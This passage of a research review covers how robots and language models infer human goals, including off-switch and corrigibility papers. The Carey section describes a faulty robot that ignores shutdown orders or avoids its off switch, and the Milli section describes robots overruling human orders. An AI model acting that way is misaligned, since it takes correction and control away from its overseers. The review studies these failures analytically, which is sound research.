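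To learn what counts as a low β, Bobu and colleagues recorded single corrections from another 12 people who had been told what to correct. They calculated β for each correction twice over, so to speak, with the relevant feature in the robot's list and with it left out. It was significantly higher when the feature was there. From these data the robot can estimate p, the probability that its features explain a given correction, and it uses p to scale what it learns:

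θ_new = θ_old − α p (Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

Here α is the size of the learning step, and the bracketed term is the difference between the features of the pushed motion and those of the planned one. When p = 1, this is the standard rule, which updates the weights after every push, and when p = 0, the weights don't change.

The user study compared this rule with the standard one in a two-by-two design, testing each rule both when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting and when it lacked one. The 12 participants were aged 18 to 30, and 10 had a technical background. In two of the four tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants saw the desired motion, then pushed the robot's arm to correct its path without knowing which rule was running.

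Bobu and colleagues measured regret, meaning how far the features of the robot's motion were from those of the desired motion. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β gave significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and the weights shifted less during learning. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the two rules. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small disadvantage to estimating β, but regret in that condition was nearly the same under both rules.

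In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule. For example, they reported less need to undo changes that their own corrections had caused. Their ratings of whether the robot understood how they wanted the task done, and whether it did the task that way, did not differ significantly. These results are roughly what one would expect. When someone pushes the arm to straighten a tilted cup, a robot that knows only about height no longer draws a false lesson about height, but it still does not learn to hold the cup upright.

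### Longer lists and better questions

Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their method is perhaps that misspecification can look like slight noise. A robot with three features will be unable to explain many motions. If it has 300 features, or a neural network that can represent almost any cost, some goal will fit nearly any individual demonstration, and β will be high whether or not that goal is the right one. Only a large and varied set of demonstrations could then show that no single goal explains them all. Their experiments used three features and simple movements, so they do not show how the method would perform with hundreds of features or a neural network.

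A robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure about and ask for new demonstrations, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). The method relies on the observation that people vary little on the features they are attending to. If demonstrations vary a lot in their distance from the laptop, the person either does not care about the laptop or had too much else to think about. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". In a study with 12 participants, these explained requests improved the learned goal slightly, by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while asking for more demonstrations without an explanation made it worse by 0.018. The experimenters had arranged for the explanation always to name the correct feature.

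The robot can only ask about features on its list. Merker and colleagues assume that the list contains everything relevant, and so does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which presents a related method that uses comparisons between motions. If the person's body is missing from the list, the robot may ask about the laptop, and a cooperative person will answer. The bank's assistant has the same problem when it asks how much money to send and to whom.

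### Obeying a correction without understanding it

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working close to a person might ignore a correction it cannot explain and carry on with its task. This is fairly harmless when the correction is a push, because the arm gives way under the person's hand and later returns to its planned path. The same policy would be dangerous if the person ordered the robot to stop.

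Much of the work on whether robots accept such orders builds on *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It argues that a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch working if it is uncertain about what people want and treats their actions as evidence of what they want. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and switching off is also worth 0. A person who chooses well will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so letting them decide is worth 5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to defer without a separate rule telling it to obey.

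Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, point out that complete obedience has a drawback because people make mistakes. A self-driving car, for example, should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. They study a robot that receives an order at each step, infers the person's weights from all the orders so far, and takes the best action under those weights, even if it differs from the latest order. They prove that if the robot's model is right, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that it sometimes disobeys unless the person never errs.

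Milli and colleagues then simulated robots whose model of the person was wrong. The robot had 10 actions to choose from, and its model either lacked features the person cared about or included irrelevant ones. A robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. It treated orders that depended on a missing feature as mistakes and overruled them in favour of a goal the person did not have. A robot with extra features obeyed more than one with the correct list, but it still eventually outperformed blind obedience because, after enough orders, it learned that the extra features didn't matter. Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is far better than having too few.

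This seems to conflict with the warning from Bobu and colleagues that a richer hypothesis space makes misspecification harder to detect, but both can be true. The simulations included extra features alongside all the right ones, whereas Bobu and colleagues worry about a long list that still lacks the right one. A designer who keeps adding features can't easily tell which kind of list they have.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. Suppose the robot can choose among three actions that score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on its two features. No weighting of the features makes the middle action the single best one, because one of the extremes is always better unless all three tie. If a person orders the middle action anyway, they have either made a mistake or care about something the two features don't capture. The robot therefore starts by obeying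 every order for a trial period. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action having seen only that order. If its model is right, the two actions should nearly always match. If they differ too often, the robot stops relying on its own judgement and keeps obeying.

In the simulations, a trial period of 10 orders improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. The robot detects much the same problem as one that finds β low for every goal, but the recommended response is nearly the opposite of dismissing the input. The proposals are easier to reconcile if complying and learning are separate decisions, because a robot can follow a correction it can't explain without drawing conclusions from it.

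### Carey's faulty robot

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that none of this can be relied on when the robot's own assumptions are wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch result: person and robot share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. (Researchers now often call these assistance games.)

In Carey's example, continuing with a plan is worth 2 to the person in one situation and −50 in another, and the two are equally likely. Shutting down is worth 0. A programmer's error, which occurs in 10% of robots, flips a sign, so the faulty robot values continuing at 2 in the first situation and 54 in the second. The robot is uncertain which situation it is in, as the off-switch argument requires, but it values continuing above shutting down in both. When the person orders a shutdown, neither hypothesis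 explains the order, so the robot can only attribute it to one of the rare mistakes it expects people to make. The robot's hypotheses don't include the person's true goal, so its uncertainty doesn't cover the possibility that it has the goal wrong.

The faulty robot meets the disastrous situation 5% of the time, which lowers the person's average score by 2.5. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever orders they give. Adding a shutdown command does not help, since the robot ignores it. If the designers hard-code obedience to that command, the person can average a gain of 0.9.

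Even then, a robot that finds a way to avoid giving the person a chance to stop it will take it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even robots that work correctly shut down for no reason. A reward that exactly offsets what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the shutdown button would leave the robot even slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

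Carey chose these numbers, and the outcome depends on them. If 1% of robots had the error instead of 10%, the person would gain about 1.2 on average without any shutdown command. The game proves that uncertainty about goals does not guarantee obedience, but it doesn't measure how often real systems would fail in this way.

Carey's objection to the test for missing features applies regardless of such numbers. Suppose a person always orders the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats the two as the same. The robot predicts every order perfectly, so its model passes the test, but it then performs the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down. The same problem applies to β, because a robot can only compare a person's behaviour with alternatives it can tell apart.

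*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* is a post written mainly by Rachel Freedman. Its co-author Adam Gleave replies in a comment that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Gleave also doubts that strict obedience is desirable, since an assistant that asked for approval before every minor action would be useless. Gleave would prefer one that asks when it is really uncertain, but grants that this works only if the uncertainty is well calibrated. A system convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may dismiss their request for chocolate as a failure to admit their own tastes.

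The first reply is true but does not answer Carey's main point, which is that too much has to go right for the shutdown command to work. The command is meant for when everything else has failed, yet in the off-switch argument it works only if the robot's prior and its whole description of possible goals are free of serious errors. Carey would rather have it depend on one small module that is simple enough to verify, can override the rest of the system, and gives the rest of the system no incentive to remove it. Carey did not build such a module, and the examples with the avoidable button show that the last requirement is hard to meet.

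The post shows that a correct model may not be enough either. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds in which to act. It proposes an action worth −1, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot does better by staying on, doing nothing for a round and then proposing something else, which might be worth +1. Letting the person also say "wait" fixes this case, because the robot can then infer from an order to shut down that no other proposal is worth hearing.

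Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates obedience from the task, much as Carey does. It gives an agent five separate objectives, including deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible and, ranked last, the task itself. The ranking is strict, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh deference. An error in the description of the task, such as a flipped sign or a missing feature, would then no longer be enough to make the agent ignore an order to stop, though an error in the description of deference still could.

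## Inferring or serving goals without a fixed list

The banking assistant and the robot arm both choose from a list of goals that somebody wrote beforehand. Definitions of goal recognition, the task of working out what someone wants from what they do, often include such a list. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019), for example, defines the problem with a set of possible goals that must include the correct one.

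People infer each other's goals without a fixed list. If a friend gets up from the couch and walks to the kitchen, you might guess that they want a snack or a cup of tea. Tea becomes less likely once they open the fridge. If a machine could also come up with hypotheses as it went along, it might avoid the problem of a goal missing from its list.

### Proposing goals and filtering them

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, built a model of how people might do this. They tested it on Block Words, a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell roughly 150 to 800 English words. Exact Bayesian inference has to work out how a player would build every one of them, so its cost grows with the number of words. The model instead keeps a small number of guesses, N, and revises them after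 each move:

1. It proposes N new words. Usually it takes the tower the player has just added to and completes it, using statistics on which letters occur together in English. If the blocks read "ink" from top to bottom, "pink" is a likely proposal.
2. For each new word, it simulates how a reasonably efficient player would spell it, and calculates how probable the moves so far would be. As with the robot arm, costlier moves are less probable.
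3. It weights each new word by the joint probability of the word and the moves, divided by the probability of proposing that word. The division stops a word from gaining an advantage just because it comes to mind easily.
4. It updates the weights of the older guesses using the latest move.
5. It draws N guesses from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merges duplicates.

Suppose the player now puts "t" on top of "p". "Pink" still completes "ink", but a player who wanted to spell it would need the "p" free. With β = 1, the value Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, a move is about one-seventh as probable as the best move if it leaves a route two steps longer. "Pink" therefore loses most of its weight and will probably drop out.

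A partly built word is a subgoal, and the proposals depend on knowledge of which subgoals go together. Similarly, a boiled kettle in a kitchen would suggest that the goal is to make tea.

### People and models in Block Words

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people in the US, each of whom watched animations of 8 of 16 scenarios. Participants knew only that the word they had to guess was English and three to eight letters long. Each animation paused at set points, where participants could type in as many guesses as they liked and delete old ones. A correct answer earned 10 cents divided by the number of guesses, which discouraged listing every possible word. The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 responses, mostly because the participant had added guesses without deleting any.

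In some scenarios, completing the visible letters was enough to find the word the player was spelling. In others, the moves ruled out some obvious completions, the word was long or uncommon ("wizard", "chump"), or the early moves suggested a different word.

The study compared people's guesses with those of the full model, proposals alone, and exact inference over every English word the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words, depending on the scenario). On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, the full model scored about 0.35 when it kept only two guesses at a time, exact inference scored 0.31, and proposals alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. These gaps are small, and two random halves of the participants scored only 0.44 against each other. The evidence for filtering is clearer in scenarios where the moves ruled out obvious completions. In those, both people and the full model were considerably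 more accurate than proposals alone. Overall, the full model was about as accurate as exact inference while tracking far fewer words.

Misleading early moves produced garden-path effects, named after sentences that lead readers towards a wrong reading. In one scenario, the early moves suggested "atom" and "custom" but were only preparation for spelling something else. After eight moves, people and the two-guess model still gave these words a lot of weight. Exact inference was much less certain at the start because it covered every word. The model tends to recover from misleading starts when it keeps more guesses, because it proposes new words after every move, while people held on to their first ideas for longer.

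### Goals that are never proposed

Filtering removes bad guesses but cannot add a missing one. Suppose the true word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming up each time the model makes a proposal. With two proposals per move, the chance that it comes up within ten moves is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 50 proposals per move, it is about 39%. Dividing by the proposal probability gives a rare word extra weight when it comes up, but doesn't help in runs where it never appears. In those runs, one wrong guess can end up with nearly all the probability, as on the bank's list. A check like the robot's situational confidence could still show that no surviving guess explains the moves well.

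So familiarity matters again, at the proposal step. This is still an improvement on a fixed list, because an unfamiliar goal may be considered, and more proposals make that more likely. But some goals can never be proposed. The players in Block Words always spelled English words, which the participants knew and the models assumed. If a player had spelled a Polish surname, the model could not have proposed it and would have chosen whichever English word fitted best.

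### Language models as proposers

A language model's training data contains far more goals than any developer could list, so the model is an obvious source of candidate goals. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to suggest a few hypotheses about what a person wants or believes, discards the unlikely ones, and weighs the rest with Bayes' rule. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games so that the set of goals can grow and shrink during a conversation. For example, a shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". The paper's system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose, remove and rank goals after each exchange.

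*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model identified the goals of people wearing recording devices 84% of the time on a multiple-choice test, against 93% for humans. Because the test supplied the options, it can't show how often the true goal is missing when a model proposes goals itself.

*Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) comes closer to a direct count. It used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to extract goals from 34 interview transcripts and compared them with goals written by the interviewers. GPT-4o's output matched 173 of the interviewers' goals and had no match for 76, and the paper gives an overall match rate of 62%. Roughly a third of the interviewers' goals were therefore missing from the output, although some of them did not come from the transcripts.

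Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately, on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates were 20 rephrasings of the five answer options, and so always included the right answer, their best ranking method chose correctly every time. When the system had to generate ten candidates from the question, accuracy fell to 33%. Six other methods scored between 27% and 37% in that condition, so the choice of ranking method made little difference. Some of the 67% of errors may have come from ranking a wrong candidate above a right one, rather than from failing to generate the right answer. Quiz answers are also only a rough proxy for what users want.

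*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging figures. In 967 simulated cooking sessions, a person with one of 30 recipes in mind stated preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast" and started to cook. The robot used a language model to propose dishes based on the preferences and actions. Without asking any questions, it had the right dish among its top three guesses at 98% of the steps. GOOD, a method that uses only the conversation, reached 90%.

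The recipes were all pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies or parfaits. The robot had no list of them, but a language model already has plenty of information about these dishes, so the test provides little evidence about novel goals. Surprisingly, a version that was given the list of 30 recipes did worse, with the right one in its top three at 89% of steps. Perhaps the scoring was more lenient when the robot described dishes in its own words.

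Drawing more proposals may not help much if a model keeps repeating the same few. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for many different explanations of the same data, using puzzles for which the researchers could list every valid explanation. The models' explanations were often valid, but as the number of valid ones grew, the models repeated themselves more and found a smaller share. Changing how the models sampled helped somewhat. If K hypotheses have a combined probability of α, then N samples yield on average at most K + N(1 − α) different hypotheses. For example, if five hypotheses have a combined probability of 99%, 100 samples yield at most six different ones on average. The puzzles were scientific, but the bound applies equally to hypotheses about user goals.

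Asking the model again after a failure has a related weakness. In *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026), a language model proposes new hypotheses when the old ones run out, and their quality depends strongly on whether the model handles that kind of data reliably. An unusual user is therefore likely to get worse proposals when good ones matter most.

Questions help when the right goal is among the candidates. The robot of Ghose and colleagues asked roughly two questions per session, which raised the share of steps where its top guess was right from 58% to between 75% and 79%. It asks when its probabilities are spread widely enough over the proposed dishes. If a familiar dish gets most of the probability because the real one was never proposed, the robot carries on without asking. When it does ask, the answer goes back to the language model as text, so a surprising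 answer can still prompt a new proposal.

In principle, GOOD's ranking method has a better safeguard. A language model compares the candidates in pairs, and if both look unlikely, both are counted as losing. Every candidate can therefore score low at once, which softmax does not allow, and the system can choose to keep talking instead of acting. The quiz test counted only whether the top candidate was right, so it didn't measure how well this works when the true goal is missing.

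### Helping without naming the goal

An assistant could also stop guessing the goal and make it easier for the person to reach whatever they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose that it should increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

Here s is the current situation, A is a sequence of the person's actions, and S is the situation it leads to. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If actions have predictable results, the empowerment E is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits, while someone locked in one room has an empowerment of 0. Opening a door too small for the person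 doesn't increase E, and neither does adding a second door to a room they can already reach.

Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference on a simulated grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner or the centre. An assistant that could not see the person's goal moved the blocks. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials.

| Assistant's method | Person in corner | Person in centre |
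|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 100% |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% | 55% |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and the two stayed stuck. Making every space a candidate guaranteed that the true goal was on the list, but it worked no better because the assistant moved blocks while still unsure. Empowerment avoided this problem but took longer, so goal inference is the better method when the list is short and correct. From the centre, the person needed 4.8 steps on average with empowerment, compared with 2.6 when the assistant chose between two candidates that included the true goal.

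In the same study, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a difficult spacecraft-landing game, with a software copilot that had no access to the landing site's location. Adding a rough measure of empowerment to the copilot's training raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%.

### Objections to empowerment

When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, presumably because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere. A banking assistant trained this way might have a similar fault. A customer with less money can do fewer things, so the assistant would not send money to the three friends, but it might also fail to pay the rent.

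*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer options for vacations, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having a child for that reason.

Myers and colleagues also proved that empowerment can guarantee a minimum level of success, on average. They measure empowerment from what the person actually does, rather than from the best the person could do. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, the person's average reward is at least a positive constant times the square root of this quantity. But the average is over all possible goals, and the proof assumes that these are spread evenly over every situation the person could be in. Real goals are not spread evenly, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a particular person with a particular goal.

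Estimating how many situations a person can reach is hard too. Du and colleagues could count them on a small grid, but for Lunar Lander they used the spread of final positions in ten random simulations. Myers and colleagues found that Du's method did worse than an assistant acting at random in harder versions of the grid, with more blocks. Their own method learns to predict how actions affect later situations. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it scored 91, against 69 for a random assistant and 5 for Du's method. However, it was tested only with simulated partners, and it needs to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game.

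Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained assistants to help one user on simulated grids that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids. Similarly, a scheduling assistant could keep a manager's calendar flexible by reserving all the good meeting rooms, leaving none for colleagues.

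A version for language models avoids much of the computation. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, reason that a programmer has little influence over the result while typing predictable code. They trained a coding assistant to write such code and stop at the next real decision, which they took to be the point where a language model could no longer predict the text with enough confidence. In a blind study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using it more than a model without this training that was limited to short suggestions. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%).

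This assistant never has to identify the programmer's goal, but its training depends on a language model's predictions of what usually comes next. If a programmer writes several standard-looking lines and then means to depart from the standard solution, the assistant may confidently suggest the standard next line. All the experiments used competitive-programming problems, and Ellis and colleagues say that other code may need a better way of estimating what is predictable. The programmer sees each suggestion before accepting it, so a wrong guess usually wastes only the moment it takes to read.

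## How language models answer a familiar question in place of the one asked

One view is that a language model treats an unusual request as the common one it most resembles, because its responses now depend on how often each kind of request appeared in its training data, rather than on a fixed list of goals. A general-purpose assistant may still seem to avoid the problem, since it can respond to any request, including the one about the dinner bill, and if a developer gives it a list of goals, it can say that none of them fits.

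There is good evidence that language models can recognize unfamiliar requests. In one run of Löwe and Silcock's text-sorting system, the small model GPT-5-mini sorted the 5,500 test requests from the 2019 benchmark into categories written by a larger model, with "out of scope" as an extra option. It caught 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests (89%), compared with 66% for the best classifier in the 2019 tests, and wrongly rejected only 96 of the other 4,500 requests. Some of the remaining disagreements come from errors in the benchmark. For example, it labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope, although weather is one of its 150 intents.

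Other errors look like the old ones. The classifier could have answered "out of scope", but it put "restart my newspaper delivery for monday" in a category for placing orders, which its explanation described as only the "closest" fit. It also put a question about a credit card's cashback rate in a category for checking a rewards balance.

The result also depends on who writes the list of categories. In another run, the same system created new categories, such as general trivia and household how-to, for the many requests that did not fit the existing ones. It put 711 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests into some category. This is reasonable for sorting text, but adding a category does not enable a banking assistant to handle the requests in it.

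In these tests, the developer gives the model a list and tells it to check whether anything fits. Ordinary users don't do that. To find out what models do without such an instruction, several groups of researchers have altered familiar questions so that the usual answer is wrong, then counted how often models still give that answer.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, since Monday is one night after Sunday, but the question still looks like a riddle.

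For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one in this way. In another pair, the original riddle says that a basket holds six eggs and six people each take one, yet one egg is still in the basket. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

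Nine language models answered all 60 questions ten times each, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. A hundred adults at Princeton University each answered six of the questions on paper, three genuine riddles and three altered ones. The models did much better on the genuine riddles, and the people did much better on the altered ones. The table shows the averages and the results for four of the nine models. Its last column gives the share of genuine riddles that a model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

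| | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |

The recall test provides the most direct evidence that familiarity causes the errors. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, and its odds of correctly answering the altered version were 24% lower.

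Accuracy slightly understates the effect because Fascendini and colleagues accepted any logically valid answer. In the altered cowboy riddle, "the horse is called Sunday" still counts as correct, since a horse called Sunday can leave on a Monday, but someone who had understood the question would have no reason to mention the horse. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each answer relied on a trick. The models used a trick on about half of the altered riddles, while people did so on 12%. Of the models' wrong answers on altered riddles, 91% involved a trick.

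Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but used a trick on only about 3% of the altered ones. A model can evidently recall a riddle and still detect that it has been altered. The study does not explain why Gemini differs.

The test also put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. None of them used its thinking mode, which would have let it reason at length before answering. They saw each question in isolation, whereas each person saw a mixture and could have worked out that some questions had plain answers. Some of the altered riddles are also odd questions. The answer to "What do you call a fly with wings?" is "a fly", but anyone who asks this in real life probably has a joke in mind.

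### Overrides in the written reasoning

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model overlooked the changed detail or noticed it and set it aside. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps, and these sometimes reveal which it was.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 competition-style mathematics problems and wrote 80 variants of ten classic puzzles. In one of these puzzles, Fibonacci's rabbits, pairs of rabbits breed every month and the solver works out how the population grows. One variant makes the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A reasoning model considered this reading, dismissed it as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and calculated the usual growth. Another prompt included a statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.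 The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Jang and colleagues sort such overrides into three kinds. A model may try out so many interpretations that it abandons the obvious one, treat the wording as a possible typo or mistranslation, or attend to only part of the instructions.

They also measured how closely the reasoning followed the usual solution, by splitting it into paragraphs and checking whether each paragraph's text was closer to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. Accuracy hardly suffered when fewer than about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, but it dropped sharply above that. When a reasoning model ended up with a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs tended to rise as the reasoning went on. Textual similarity is a crude measure, since solutions to related problems share a lot of vocabulary,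 but the pattern fits the rabbit example.

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) includes an altered version of a familiar probability puzzle. In the usual version, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and the probability is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. Two of the answers gave each ant a choice of direction without comment, while the third included a note interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

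The paper covers 149 variants of 25 puzzles. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but on the variants the best of them, OpenAI's o3, was right 60% of the time and GPT-4o 30%. These scores reflect every kind of error, so they don't measure how often a model answered the original puzzle instead of the variant. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that most errors came from recalling solutions or overcomplicating a simple question.

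Some of the official answers are debatable too. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge or getting its fur wet, and the official answer is that the dog is bald. The scorers gave credit only for answers that matched the official one, even if another explanation was plausible. The authors rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers.

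### When restoring the usual question is a good guess

A model that answers the usual question could be making a sensible inference, because the phrase "randomly pick the clockwise direction" reads like a slip. Suppose that for every person who wants the altered ant puzzle solved, 1,000 people want the usual one, and 1 in 100 of them garbles it in exactly this way. Then 10 of every 11 people who send this text want the usual puzzle's answer, 3/4.

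Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this defence based on the claim that a question that looks like a riddle nearly always has a trick. They reply that the label makes no difference, because the models still fail to check whether the content calls for a trick. This reply doesn't fit every case, since the reasoning that Jang and colleagues collected shows that some models do examine the content and then discount what they find. Jang and colleagues also grant that suspecting a user's error isn't wrong in itself.

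The defence is much stronger in some cases than in others. A user could easily type "clockwise" by accident, but is unlikely to write by accident that a problem is not a Tower of Hanoi problem. A wrong guess also does more harm when the user can't see it. The answer that stated its interpretation of the ants lets the user correct it. With the two answers that gave each ant a choice without saying so, the user would have to read the working closely to notice the assumption.

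### Whether longer reasoning helps

In 2025, reasoning for longer often made models more likely to make these mistakes. Several of the models that Jang and colleagues tested can run with their reasoning mode on or off, which allows a fairly clean comparison. The table gives their accuracy on the altered puzzles in each mode.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
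| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Qwen3-32B followed the new conditions less with reasoning on than with it off, but not because it overlooked them. A language model acting as judge found that the opening paragraphs reflected the conditions in 96% of responses with reasoning on, up from 84% with it off.

A tight limit on the length of its reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 30% to 51% on the altered problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. The same limit lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%. The researchers also tried hints, for example that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow it as written. The best of three hints raised accuracy on the altered problems to 43% without lowering it on the originals.

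In *Phantom Recall*, "thinking" models did better than "non-thinking" ones, which appears to contradict this. But the paper compared different models, such as o3 with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the thinking models may have done better for reasons other than thinking.

More recent results favour reasoning. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight models, each with and without reasoning, on 50 textbook probability exercises and 20 problems designed to make an intuitive answer tempting. Average accuracy was 96% on the textbook exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems. Reasoning made little difference on the textbook exercises, which left hardly any room to improve, but it helped considerably on the counterintuitive problems for every model except Mistral Large 3. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored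 highest on those problems, at 84%.

Low scores on counterintuitive problems aren't enough to show that a model answered a different question, because the problems may just be hard. One of the 20 problems, based on the Monty Hall problem, tests directly whether a model did so. In the Monty Hall problem, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide sheep. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a sheep, and the contestant can then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times out of three.

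In the altered version the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back. The host can't tell it from the other sheep. He opens a door at random from those that hide a sheep and that the contestant did not pick, and reveals the ordinary one. There are three equally likely cases:

- The contestant picked the valuable sheep. The host then had to reveal the ordinary one.
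- The contestant picked the car. The host would reveal the ordinary sheep only half the time.
- The contestant picked the ordinary sheep. The host could not have revealed it, so this case is ruled out.

The contestant is therefore twice as likely to have picked the valuable sheep as the car, and should stay with the first door. Several models gave the famous answer, which is to switch.

Avena and colleagues also did the reverse, disguising classic paradoxes while keeping their mathematical structure. Nearly all the models solved the paradoxes in their usual wording, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions, and fell most among models that weren't reasoning. So their success on the classics depended partly on recognising the text. Some of the stronger models named the original problem despite the disguise.

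Models have improved. When Avena and colleagues repeated classic psychological tests on current models, they no longer found the errors reported in earlier studies, although the models' familiarity with the tests may partly explain this. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of the altered riddles correctly even without a thinking mode. In 2025, reasoning often increased errors on altered puzzles, but by mid-2026 it mostly reduced errors on problems with a tempting wrong answer. The three sets of questions differ too much to calculate a rate of improvement. The 2026 set of counterintuitive problems is also so small that a single problem changes the score by five percentage points. All the models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the latest ones may well perform better.

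### When "none of the above" is the right answer

Researchers can also use multiple-choice exams to test whether a model can reject every familiar option. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) took questions with a single definite answer from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and replaced the correct option with "None of the above". A model with the relevant knowledge should reject the remaining options and pick the new one.

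Across 28 models, accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the correct option. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Scores barely changed when the phrase replaced a wrong option, so the models had trouble with it only when it was the correct answer.

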